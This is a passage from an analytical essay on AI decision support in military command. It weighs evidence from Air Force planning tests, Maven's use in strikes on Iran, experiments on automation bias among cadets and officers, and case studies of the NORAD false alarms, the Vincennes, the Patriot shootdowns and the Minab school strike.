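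The plan then has to reach someone with the authority to approve it. Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the DASH programme, points out that an air battle manager can't order a cyber or space attack and can only prepare the options for a general. If the decision goes to a head of government, software can deliver the plan sooner but can do little to shorten conversations with ministers, allies or the other side.

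American air campaign planning, for example, runs on a 72-hour cycle that turns a commander's guidance into a day's flights. Planners spend the first 12 hours on the guidance. They then spend 24 hours choosing targets, 30 hours matching them with weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers, and 6 hours writing the order, which they issue 12 hours before the first flights.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that an AI-DSS could speed up the steps that take 60 of these 72 hours. That total counts 12 hours twice, because choosing targets overlaps with matching them to aircraft, so the steps take up 48 hours of the cycle. If software did all of them instantly, the cycle would still take 24 hours, a third of its current length.

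Their specific estimates imply a smaller speedup. They think software could schedule aircraft in a few hours instead of 12 to 18. If "a few" means three, and nothing else delays the planners, the whole cycle would take 57 to 63 hours, which is 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as before.

No system of the kind they propose exists yet, and they consider access to data a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Separate units keep much of the information in their own spreadsheets and slides.

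Faster planning might help most with late changes. Planners fix the target list 36 hours before the flights begin, and adding a target after that can mean moving aircraft, crews and tankers throughout the plan. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, was repeatedly frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit targets that had suddenly become urgent. Software that reworked the schedule in minutes would help such a commander even if the normal planning cycle stayed at 72 hours.

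Speeding up one step can also move the delay elsewhere. Maven helps artillery units find targets faster, so they use up shells faster, but the staff who plan resupply still gather much of their information by voice, email and chat.

### How fair were the tests?

The headline result of DASH-3 compares the best of several AI tools with ordinary human performance. The Air Force has not published scores for the other tools. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average team, or the best tool with the best team. The best tool's score matters because an air force can buy that tool, but the tool that does best on one set of problems may not do best on the next.

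The human participants were also at a disadvantage. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports that the organisers deliberately set problems outside the participants' normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants had about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand and often forgot or misremembered details under pressure.

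The tools got the same documents, but the company with the best score had reformatted the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The time of under a minute does not include this preparation. In a war, someone would have to do similar work whenever an important new source of data arrived.

Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps in making an executable plan. The organisers introduced bad weather by hand because the simulation could not fully model it, which matters because the software had mishandled weather in DASH-2.

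The Air Force designed the experiments, judged the plans and announced the results, and it wants to buy software of this kind. Its officers volunteered many of these weaknesses themselves. But whether a plan is "viable" is partly a matter of opinion, and the result would be more convincing if outside judges had rated the plans without knowing which came from software.

None of the published accounts describes anyone jamming the tools' data or feeding the tools false reports. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* says the organisers of a further DASH experiment changed the rules of engagement partway through, but that tests how people and software adapt to true information. The account gives no speed figures.

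### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

American forces have now used Maven in a large war. The White House said they had struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets. They struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day. Livingstone cites a *Washington Post* report that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates that day.

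CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven, but doesn't give the earlier figure or explain how much of the increase came from the software. The United States had spent months planning the campaign, so it could have done much of the work on those targets before the first day. Over the next 37 days, the average was about 325 targets a day, roughly a third of the first day's total. That average is probably a better guide to the pace American forces could sustain, although it also depended on how many aircraft, missiles and worthwhile targets were available.

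More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds. An officer could have had longer than that to review each one, since many people could work at once and some had started long before. The Pentagon has not said how long the reviews took. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, believes the time was "exceedingly small" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Klare reports a related worry that officers may rely too much on the system, a tendency called automation bias.

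The number of strikes also doesn't measure their accuracy. Officials have blamed the strike on a school in Minab on the first day on outdated intelligence, which faster software does not update. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that introducing Maven in earlier campaigns had made targeting more accurate.

The most widely quoted accuracy figures are old. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put Maven's detection accuracy at about 60 percent, and below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In 2021 an Air Force general said that an experimental targeting tool was right about 25 percent of the time while reporting 90 percent confidence. Image recognition has improved much since then, so these figures are not good estimates of Maven's accuracy over Iran.

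O'Connor, citing Axios, reports that by July Cooper had told officials in Washington that the list of targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted". The war was still going on in November. Feldstein thinks American leaders confused the speed and scale of their strikes with military victory.

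## When does machine advice improve an officer's judgement, and when does it mislead?

Fast advice helps an officer who accepts it when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. How hard that is depends partly on what the officer has asked the software to do. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) distinguishes prediction from judgement in decision-making. Prediction means using the available data to fill in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a missile launcher or how likely its crew is to fire. Judgement means deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be.

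The general with the missile warning needed both an estimate of the chance of attack and a judgement of how bad each mistake would be. Suppose an AI-DSS gives a sound estimate of 60 percent. That would justify a strike for a general who thinks a missed attack and a needless strike equally bad, but not for one who fears starting a war and so requires at least 75 percent. More data might improve the estimate, but it cannot settle how bad it would be to start a war by mistake.

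Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machine learning makes prediction easier and so makes judgement more valuable, because the two are used together. If a commander can define the right response in advance, software can apply it everywhere. A rule to reorder shells when a depot has less than ten days' supply is easy to write. It is much harder to write a rule for when to fire on an armed man near a checkpoint, because the answer depends on details that nobody foresaw. In such cases someone on the spot has to decide how to act on each prediction, so AI can leave junior officers with more decisions to make.

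*Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), an earlier essay by the same two authors, sorts military tasks by the data available and the difficulty of the judgement.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal easy to define** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Goal hard to define** | People and machines work best together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

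A task can easily look suitable for software because its goal is clear, even when data is sparse. For example, a force may know exactly which type of launcher it wants to destroy but have only a handful of pictures of it. The enemy can also make plentiful data irrelevant by doing something new. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay adds that armies are more likely to use AI where established institutions and procedures impose some order. A crisis that nobody planned for has much less of that order.

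### Can a machine reason like a commander?

Hunter and Bowen (2023) make a stronger objection in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, arguing that command depends on a kind of reasoning that machine learning cannot supply, however much data or computing power it has.

Machine learning relies on induction, which draws general conclusions from past cases. If an attack followed in 900 of 1,000 past cases where trucks massed, trucks massing today probably mean an attack. On one view, command needs abduction, which is finding the explanation that best accounts for the facts, especially surprising ones. Suppose the trucks are massing, but the enemy has brought up no field hospitals and its radio operators are unusually careless. An officer might guess that the enemy wants to be seen and is preparing to attack somewhere else. The 1,000 past cases may contain nothing similar, because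 an enemy planning a surprise tries to avoid familiar patterns.

Hunter and Bowen also distrust evidence from games, which have fixed rules. *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* cites Goldfarb and Lindsay's doubts about a program that beat a human F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight in 2020. The program had become so used to complex opponents that a simpler one fooled it.

This objection is strong against software that only compares new pictures with old ones. It is weaker against current language models, which will suggest several explanations for the missing hospitals, including a feint, if a staff officer asks. Hunter and Bowen could reply that the model has merely learned from many accounts of feints. But the commander mainly needs a correct explanation, so how the model reached it matters if the method makes the model less reliable in new situations. Only testing can show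 whether it does, and wars provide few opportunities to test.

Language models also showed more ordinary weaknesses in an experiment at the US Army War College. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, they could not reliably calculate, reason about geography or remember earlier material over long periods. Better models or a link to mapping software might fix these faults, but would not answer Hunter and Bowen's objection.

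### When an officer should defer

If software is right more often than the officer using it, the officer should often defer to it. Wood and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Fritz that defends deferring to decision support under certain conditions. An article in War on the Rocks argues that advanced AI should shape American command decisions because operations are becoming faster and more complex. It also raises a concern about how commanders can justifiably trust "possibly brilliant but incomprehensible strategies".

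An invented example shows how strong the case for deferring to the machine is. An officer and a program each classify 100 vehicles as launchers or fuel trucks. The program gets 90 right and the officer gets 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 vehicles, and the program will be right on 27 of them. The officer can improve on the program's results only if most of the officer's overrulings are among the seven vehicles the program got wrong.

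Suppose fog cuts the program's accuracy to 50 percent but the officer still gets 70 vehicles right. They will disagree about 50 vehicles, and the officer will be right about 35 of those. Although the officer was right to defer to the program on a clear day, in fog he or she should rely on his or her own judgement when they disagree.

The officer's trust should therefore match how reliable the program is for this type of vehicle and in this weather. The officer can learn little about either from an average score in the manufacturer's tests. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone suggests that people often misjudge how much to trust AI. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two did alone.

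An officer can trust machine advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, as when the officer accepts the label "launcher" in the fog despite seeing a fuel hose. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which people miss something because the system raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgement, as when the officer keeps overruling the program on a clear day.

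Warning officers about automation bias may make them reject good advice, and praising the software may make them accept bad advice. Improving the software doesn't remove the problem, because a user who has seen 500 correct labels has little reason to examine the next one closely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

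Officers may also lose the skill they need to catch mistakes. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders learn to make sense of confused situations by repeatedly making their own decisions, and that years of deferring to software would deprive them of this practice. This is plausible, but testing it would take years, and the experiments on military users so far have been short.

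### Friend or enemy: the West Point experiment

The best direct evidence comes from a test that researchers first gave to the general public. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, released as a preprint in 2023, reports a 2022 test of 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea and urban areas of China and Russia.

Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. They could tell from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They had five practice rounds, with feedback and no time limit, then five easier and five harder rounds. In these ten rounds, the experimenters set a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and obscured parts of the aircraft. In the most difficult rounds, they hid one of the three features completely, so nobody could be sure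 of the answer.

After giving an answer, participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. The experimenters varied three things about the recommendation:

- It came from an AI algorithm or from a human analyst.
- The adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it.
- The recommendation was right or wrong.

These variations produce eight conditions. In a ninth, participants were told that their team could not reach them, and they got neither advice nor a chance to change their answer.

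Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm, while automation bias appeared among people who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their understanding. Participants' choices also depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be. But very few participants were experts, and only 25 of the 9,000 correctly answered the questions testing their knowledge of AI.

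In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. They had invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course and offered a very small amount of extra credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

The main analysis covers the easier rounds in which the advice came from an algorithm, because participants could check that advice against the picture.

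| Easier rounds with AI advice | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the algorithm was right ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI, Kahn and colleagues put the rates at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because only about half the advice was wrong.

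The figures for algorithm aversion are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked at rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, but they seem to have included rounds in which it agreed. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds and got AI advice in about 44 percent of them, or 519 rounds, which is almost exactly the number analysed. The algorithm would have been right in about 258 of these, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 as aversion. But the cadets had scored 77 percent in practice, so in most of those 229 rounds they had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The experiment therefore does not establish Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that cadets reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice.

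### What the cadets were responding to

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made almost no difference. A comparable sample of the public showed no significant response to either. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated.

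The cadets adjusted their trust according to whether the algorithm was described as tested. It is sensible to trust a well-tested adviser more, but here the experimenters decided at random whether the advice would be right, so a "tested" algorithm was wrong as often as an untested one. The results don't show that the cadets would have noticed a well-labelled system starting to fail.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets scored higher on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI, at 0.41 against 0.25. They were also more sceptical. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while more of the public agreed than disagreed. But neither the index nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice once the analysis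 included the other factors.

Something else about West Point cadets may therefore explain the difference. The academy selects its students, and they may take a military task more seriously than people answering an online survey. The public had also taken the test three years earlier, and the analysis did not adjust for the nine countries they came from. In practice the public got only 52 percent right, barely better than guessing, so many of them may not have understood the task well enough to check the advice.

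The cadets are a better stand-in for officers than the public is, but they had never commanded troops and faced no consequences for a wrong answer. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

### What senior officers trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports an October 2023 survey of more experienced officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Most were aged 36 to 55, and the American military will choose its future generals and admirals from this group.

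Each officer read descriptions of a large war in which the Army adopts a new AI technology. Lushenko varied nine features at random, including the technology's precision, its autonomy, the civilian deaths it caused and the rules that governed it. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which he converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

These officers were evidently not ready to accept every machine proposal. Their average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust to 0.47 when deaths were highest.

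However, some of their reasons for trust had little to do with accuracy. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation, nearly as much as the 0.11 gained by raising precision from the lowest level to the highest. Regulation may be desirable for other reasons, but an officer can't use it to judge whether a particular prediction is correct.

The survey also differs greatly from a real decision. Lushenko told the officers how precise each system was and how many people it had killed or saved, whereas a commander has to decide before knowing the outcome. The officers rated new battlefield technologies rather than deciding whether to accept a particular recommendation. Lushenko considers the results relevant to strategic decisions but notes that the survey did not recreate the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis.

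### Haste and suspicion

None of these three studies isolated the effect of time pressure. The aircraft test had limits of 10 and 7 seconds, but the experimenters also changed how much of the aircraft people could see. If participants relied more on advice in a harder round, the cause may have been a lack of time or information.

None of the three told participants that an enemy might have tampered with the system. One officer in Lushenko's survey raised the possibility himself, writing that if China had adopted the same technology, "they may have adopted counters to it as well". On average, though, the officers' trust in the technology did not depend on which other countries used it.

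An Australian experiment included the nearest thing to such a warning. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a 2024 test of 81 officer cadets. The cadets watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each and decided whether to shoot a person approaching friendly troops. Some clips had labels that imitated AI object recognition, and some of the labels were wrong. The researchers told all the cadets beforehand that labels might be inaccurate or misleading.

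The labels had no statistically significant effect, whether they were right or wrong. In one set of clips, the cadets made far more mistakes when the person carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. A correct label should have helped most with this kind of mistake, but it made no measurable difference.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the warning may have led the cadets to ignore the labels, or that people simply prefer what they can see for themselves. Since every cadet received the warning, the experiment can't separate these explanations. With only 81 participants, it could also have missed a modest effect. A warning that software makes mistakes also differs from a warning that an enemy is choosing them, because ordinary errors may be scattered, while an enemy would try to cause one when it matters most.

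The pilots in the Munich experiment heard a false warning of a cyberattack, but they had no AI adviser. An officer who has two minutes to decide and has just heard that someone broke into the network might accept an AI's advice because checking it takes too long, or might distrust the advice and reject it even when it is correct. No result here shows which is more likely.

The 8 percent error rate at West Point is therefore a poor guide to a crisis. The participants could check the advice against a picture and had no reason to suspect that an enemy had written it. Governments that rely on officers to catch the software's mistakes in a crisis are making an assumption these experiments have not tested. To help check this assumption, researchers could modify the aircraft test slightly by showing everyone the same pictures, giving half the participants less time, and telling half of each group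 that an enemy may have altered the algorithm.

### Where the evidence favours machine advice

Machine advice is most likely to help when relevant data are plentiful, the goal is clear and officers soon learn whether the advice was right. In the Air Force's DASH tests, software did well at matching weapons to targets. That task meets the first two conditions if the data on weapons, targets and weather are complete. Supply and maintenance often meet all three. For example, a depot that follows a forecast of how many shells it will need learns within days whether the forecast was right.

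Quick feedback lets officers adjust their trust in a program when conditions change. Suppose a program has been right 90 percent of the time, and an officer checks its next ten answers and finds five mistakes. A program that was still 90 percent accurate would make five or more mistakes in only about one in 600 such checks, so ten answers are enough to give the officer good reason to stop relying on it. But an officer watching for a nuclear attack may never see one, and so cannot learn from experience how often the warning system would detect it.

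One target can involve all of these conditions. Software can learn to recognise a missile launcher from thousands of pictures, and a drone can often confirm the identification within minutes. But there may be only a few past cases to show whether the launcher's crew will fire during a crisis, and a strike would prevent anyone from finding out. If the launcher is across a border in peacetime, the goal is also in dispute, because some ministers may want to destroy the launcher while others mainly want to avoid a war. An officer could reasonably accept the software's identification and give little weight to its forecast of what the crew will do.

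## What do real errors by machines and crews show?

The cadets who mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy faced no consequences. Accidents show what people do when a mistake can kill, and inquiries have reconstructed some of them almost second by second. American forces have received false warnings of a nuclear attack, shot down an airliner and two friendly jets, and bombed a school. Machines made some of these errors and people made others, and somebody caught the error in time only in the nuclear false alarms.

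### The NORAD false alarms

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. Screens at three other command centres, including the Pentagon's, showed the same attack. Land-based missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps ten minutes.

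Officers at the command centres held an emergency telephone conference and checked the raw data from satellites and radars, none of which had detected a launch. They called off the alert after about six minutes. By then fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had left without him. Investigators found that test data from an exercise simulating a Soviet attack had got into the live warning system, which was why the attack looked realistic.

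Early on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines and, seconds later, many more. Duty officers ordered bomber crews to start their engines and checked with NORAD, whose sensors showed no missiles. The number of missiles on the screens also kept changing without any sensible pattern, and different command posts saw different numbers. The fault came back three days later, and engineers traced it to a 46-cent chip in a device that sent messages to the command posts. NORAD constantly sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip had turned some of the zeros into twos.

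These incidents are good evidence that people can overrule a machine even when they may have only minutes to live. But the officers had several advantages. The satellites and radars did not depend on the faulty equipment, so they worked like the general's independent second sensor. The officers also had a lot of practice. A Senate report by Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart counted 147 alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. Although relations with Moscow were poor, neither incident happened during a direct military confrontation, so a surprise attack seemed unlikely to begin with.

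### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that both airliners and fighters used. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

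The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly. Its recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members told Rogers that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter, descending towards the ship and speeding up. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight. The ship sent ten radio warnings. Seven were on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and the pilots may not have realised that the other three were meant for them.

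Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, traced the F-14 label to an operator whose equipment was still set to listen for signals from the airport. The equipment had probably picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground there. After hearing "F-14", the crew seem to have interpreted later information to fit that label. Fogarty's report suggested that "stress, task-fixation, and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

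The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had reported F-14s at Bandar Abbas, and the gunboats were already shooting. A year earlier, two Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS Stark, which had not fired back. A captain who remembered the Stark would probably have been ready to fire on weaker evidence.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, but the design made this mistake easier. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to read its altitude from a small display, remember it and compare it with the next reading. Later analysts proposed that confusion over track numbers was another cause. Vincennes and another ship had given the airliner two different track numbers, and after the network merged them, the discarded number went to a distant aircraft that was descending.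 Anyone who asked about the old number could have received information about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

Both explanations fit the recordings, and neither involves a fault in the radar. The commander of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had looked at the same aircraft and judged it no threat, but his judgement did not stop Rogers from firing.

### The Patriot shootdowns

On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot system misclassified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. The battery's crew believed a missile was coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing the Tornado's two airmen.

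The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. They covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to use. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no direct link to their battalion headquarters and its wider picture of the airspace.

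Eleven days later another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes an officer ordering the launchers to "ready" after what looked like a ballistic missile appeared on the screen. The officer had not ordered anyone to fire, but the system was in auto-fire mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot radar after the jet's warning equipment indicated that an air-defence radar was tracking it. Nobody was hurt.

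A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that the Patriots rarely met a real target. They engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the main phase of the war, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms along with nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been friendly aircraft. A crew would therefore be wrong to fire on an alarm alone, even if the system identified 99.99 percent of aircraft correctly.

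The task force blamed the failures on poor electronic identification, weak links between air-defence units and largely automatic operation. It recommended giving operators more control. Automatic fire makes more sense against a heavy missile attack, when people could not keep up. The Patriots in Iraq operated under rules better suited to such an attack, although they faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

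### The school in Minab

Missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in southern Iran on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and the school's staff called parents to collect their children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Many children were still waiting when the missiles hit. Witnesses and news reports put the first explosion between about 11:16 and 11:30. Most describe two missiles, though Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, also records claims of three.

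The school building was once part of the adjacent Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between them, watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened, according to Just Security. The school had pink and blue walls and a sports field marked on its asphalt. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still listed the building as part of the base, and officers at Central Command used that data to create the coordinates for the strike.

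At least one American analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital tool that did not connect to the official target database, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the record. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates, and its automated replacement is years late. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked why the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target after the analyst's warning.

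The target-development software also warned users that intelligence was old and needed to be verified again, according to CNN's account as relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders approved strikes despite these warnings. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). So the display gave the wrong label for the building, but it also warned users to check the label before relying on it.

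Analysts have far more time to check a building that has stood in one place for years than to check an approaching aircraft. If properly rechecking one target took an analyst a full working day, a hundred analysts could have rechecked 1,000 targets in ten working days. The Americans struck about that many on the first day of the campaign, which took months to plan. The military may not have had enough qualified analysts to spare, but that would be a shortage of staff rather than time, and commanders could have postponed striking the targets with warnings on them.

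Cuts to the staff who try to prevent civilian deaths may have contributed. The Pentagon reduced its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from more than 30 people to seven, and Central Command's civilian-harm staff fell from more than ten to one, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Jason Crow (2026). Wes Bryant, who used to work at the centre, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work updating lists of schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not attack. A current list could have flagged the school even though the target database was wrong.

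### How many people died

Iranian authorities first told the *New York Times* that the attack had killed at least 175 people. Human Rights Watch (2026) repeated that figure in March, and members of Congress still used it in October. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, though in some versions the toll was 168 children and 14 adults.

On 9 April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official death toll from 168 to 156. He counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and its full range is 157 to 168, according to the Associated Press. The explosions left many bodies unrecognisable, which probably explains much of the early confusion. The best available figures are the prosecutor's revised count and Airwars's count of named dead, which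 differ by one.

### Was AI to blame?

Three weeks after the strike, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that several people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. They said the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, which staff choose in advance from a list the military has built over decades. AI mainly helps find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided this error, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

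The official investigation attributes the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon has not released the investigation's report, so the public does not know what the investigators mean by overreliance. One guess is that officers trusted a target because it appeared in Maven, and another is that they used an AI summary in place of the original intelligence.

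Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes a position between these two, arguing that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but that such systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two earlier American mistakes, a 2015 attack on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Both happened well before American forces added language models to Maven.

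AI probably did not cause the original error, but it may have made it easier to act on many old records at once, which would help reconcile these accounts. Without Maven, the target record would still have been wrong, and the analyst's note would still have been in a tool that targeting staff did not see. But the Americans might have struck far fewer targets on the first day, and staff might have examined each one for longer. Nobody outside the military knows whether the school would have been on that shorter list.

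Albergotti's claim that AI would have avoided the mistake is plausible, but AI only helps if somebody uses it to check for such mistakes. His sources said reviewers could have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new images of the compound, but the sources did not know whether anyone had. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

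### The unpublished inquiry

By 11 March, the military had already made a preliminary finding that American forces had hit the school, according to two officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). A general from outside Central Command then led a fuller investigation and submitted the results to that command in April. In May, the command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

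By early July, though, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, according to Cohen's sources. They also said Central Command had restricted access to the interviews, which could have helped officers still planning strikes on Iran. An American official replied that the outside investigation replaced the usual review, and that it took so long because the failures went back years. That may explain part of the delay, but it doesn't explain the restricted access.

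In September a United Nations fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It called the school "clearly identifiable". The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. By mid-October the Pentagon had still not publicly accepted responsibility, and Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's investigation had been almost finished for months. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to publish it until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest.

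The evidence about Minab is weaker than that for the older cases. Fogarty could compare the crew's memories with Aegis recordings, and his findings are public. Most of what is known about the decisions behind the Minab strike comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to protect their own agency or blame another. The claim that the record was outdated is well supported, because several news organisations reported it independently and satellite images show that the building had changed. The claim that commanders bypassed warnings rests on fewer sources.

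### The check that could have stopped each error

| Case | Time to decide | Mistake | Check that could expose it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 and 1980 | Perhaps 10 to 30 minutes | Displays showed missiles that did not exist | Satellites and radars | Officers checked them and called off the alert |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Under 4 minutes for the captain | Crew reported a descending fighter | Aegis altitude readings | Crew misread or confused them |
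| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Software classified a jet as a missile | Headquarters' picture of the airspace | Battery had no direct link to it |
| Minab, 2026 | Months of planning | Database called a school a military building | Current images and the 2019 note | Staff left the record uncorrected |

In every case, information that contradicted the error already existed somewhere on the American side. It prevented harm only at NORAD, where officers could get it quickly and had a routine for checking it before acting. In the other cases, the person deciding needed to see the right data in a form that was hard to misread, and collecting more data would have helped little.

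Having a person in the process did not guarantee a check either. People approved the attacks on the airliner, the Tornado and the school. The crew that fired on the Tornado mostly repeated the machine's classification, because they had no other source and had trained to trust it. On the Vincennes the human decision made things worse, since the recorded data was evidence against firing. These cases are few and became famous because of how they ended, so they can't show how often people correct machines or how often machines would do better alone.

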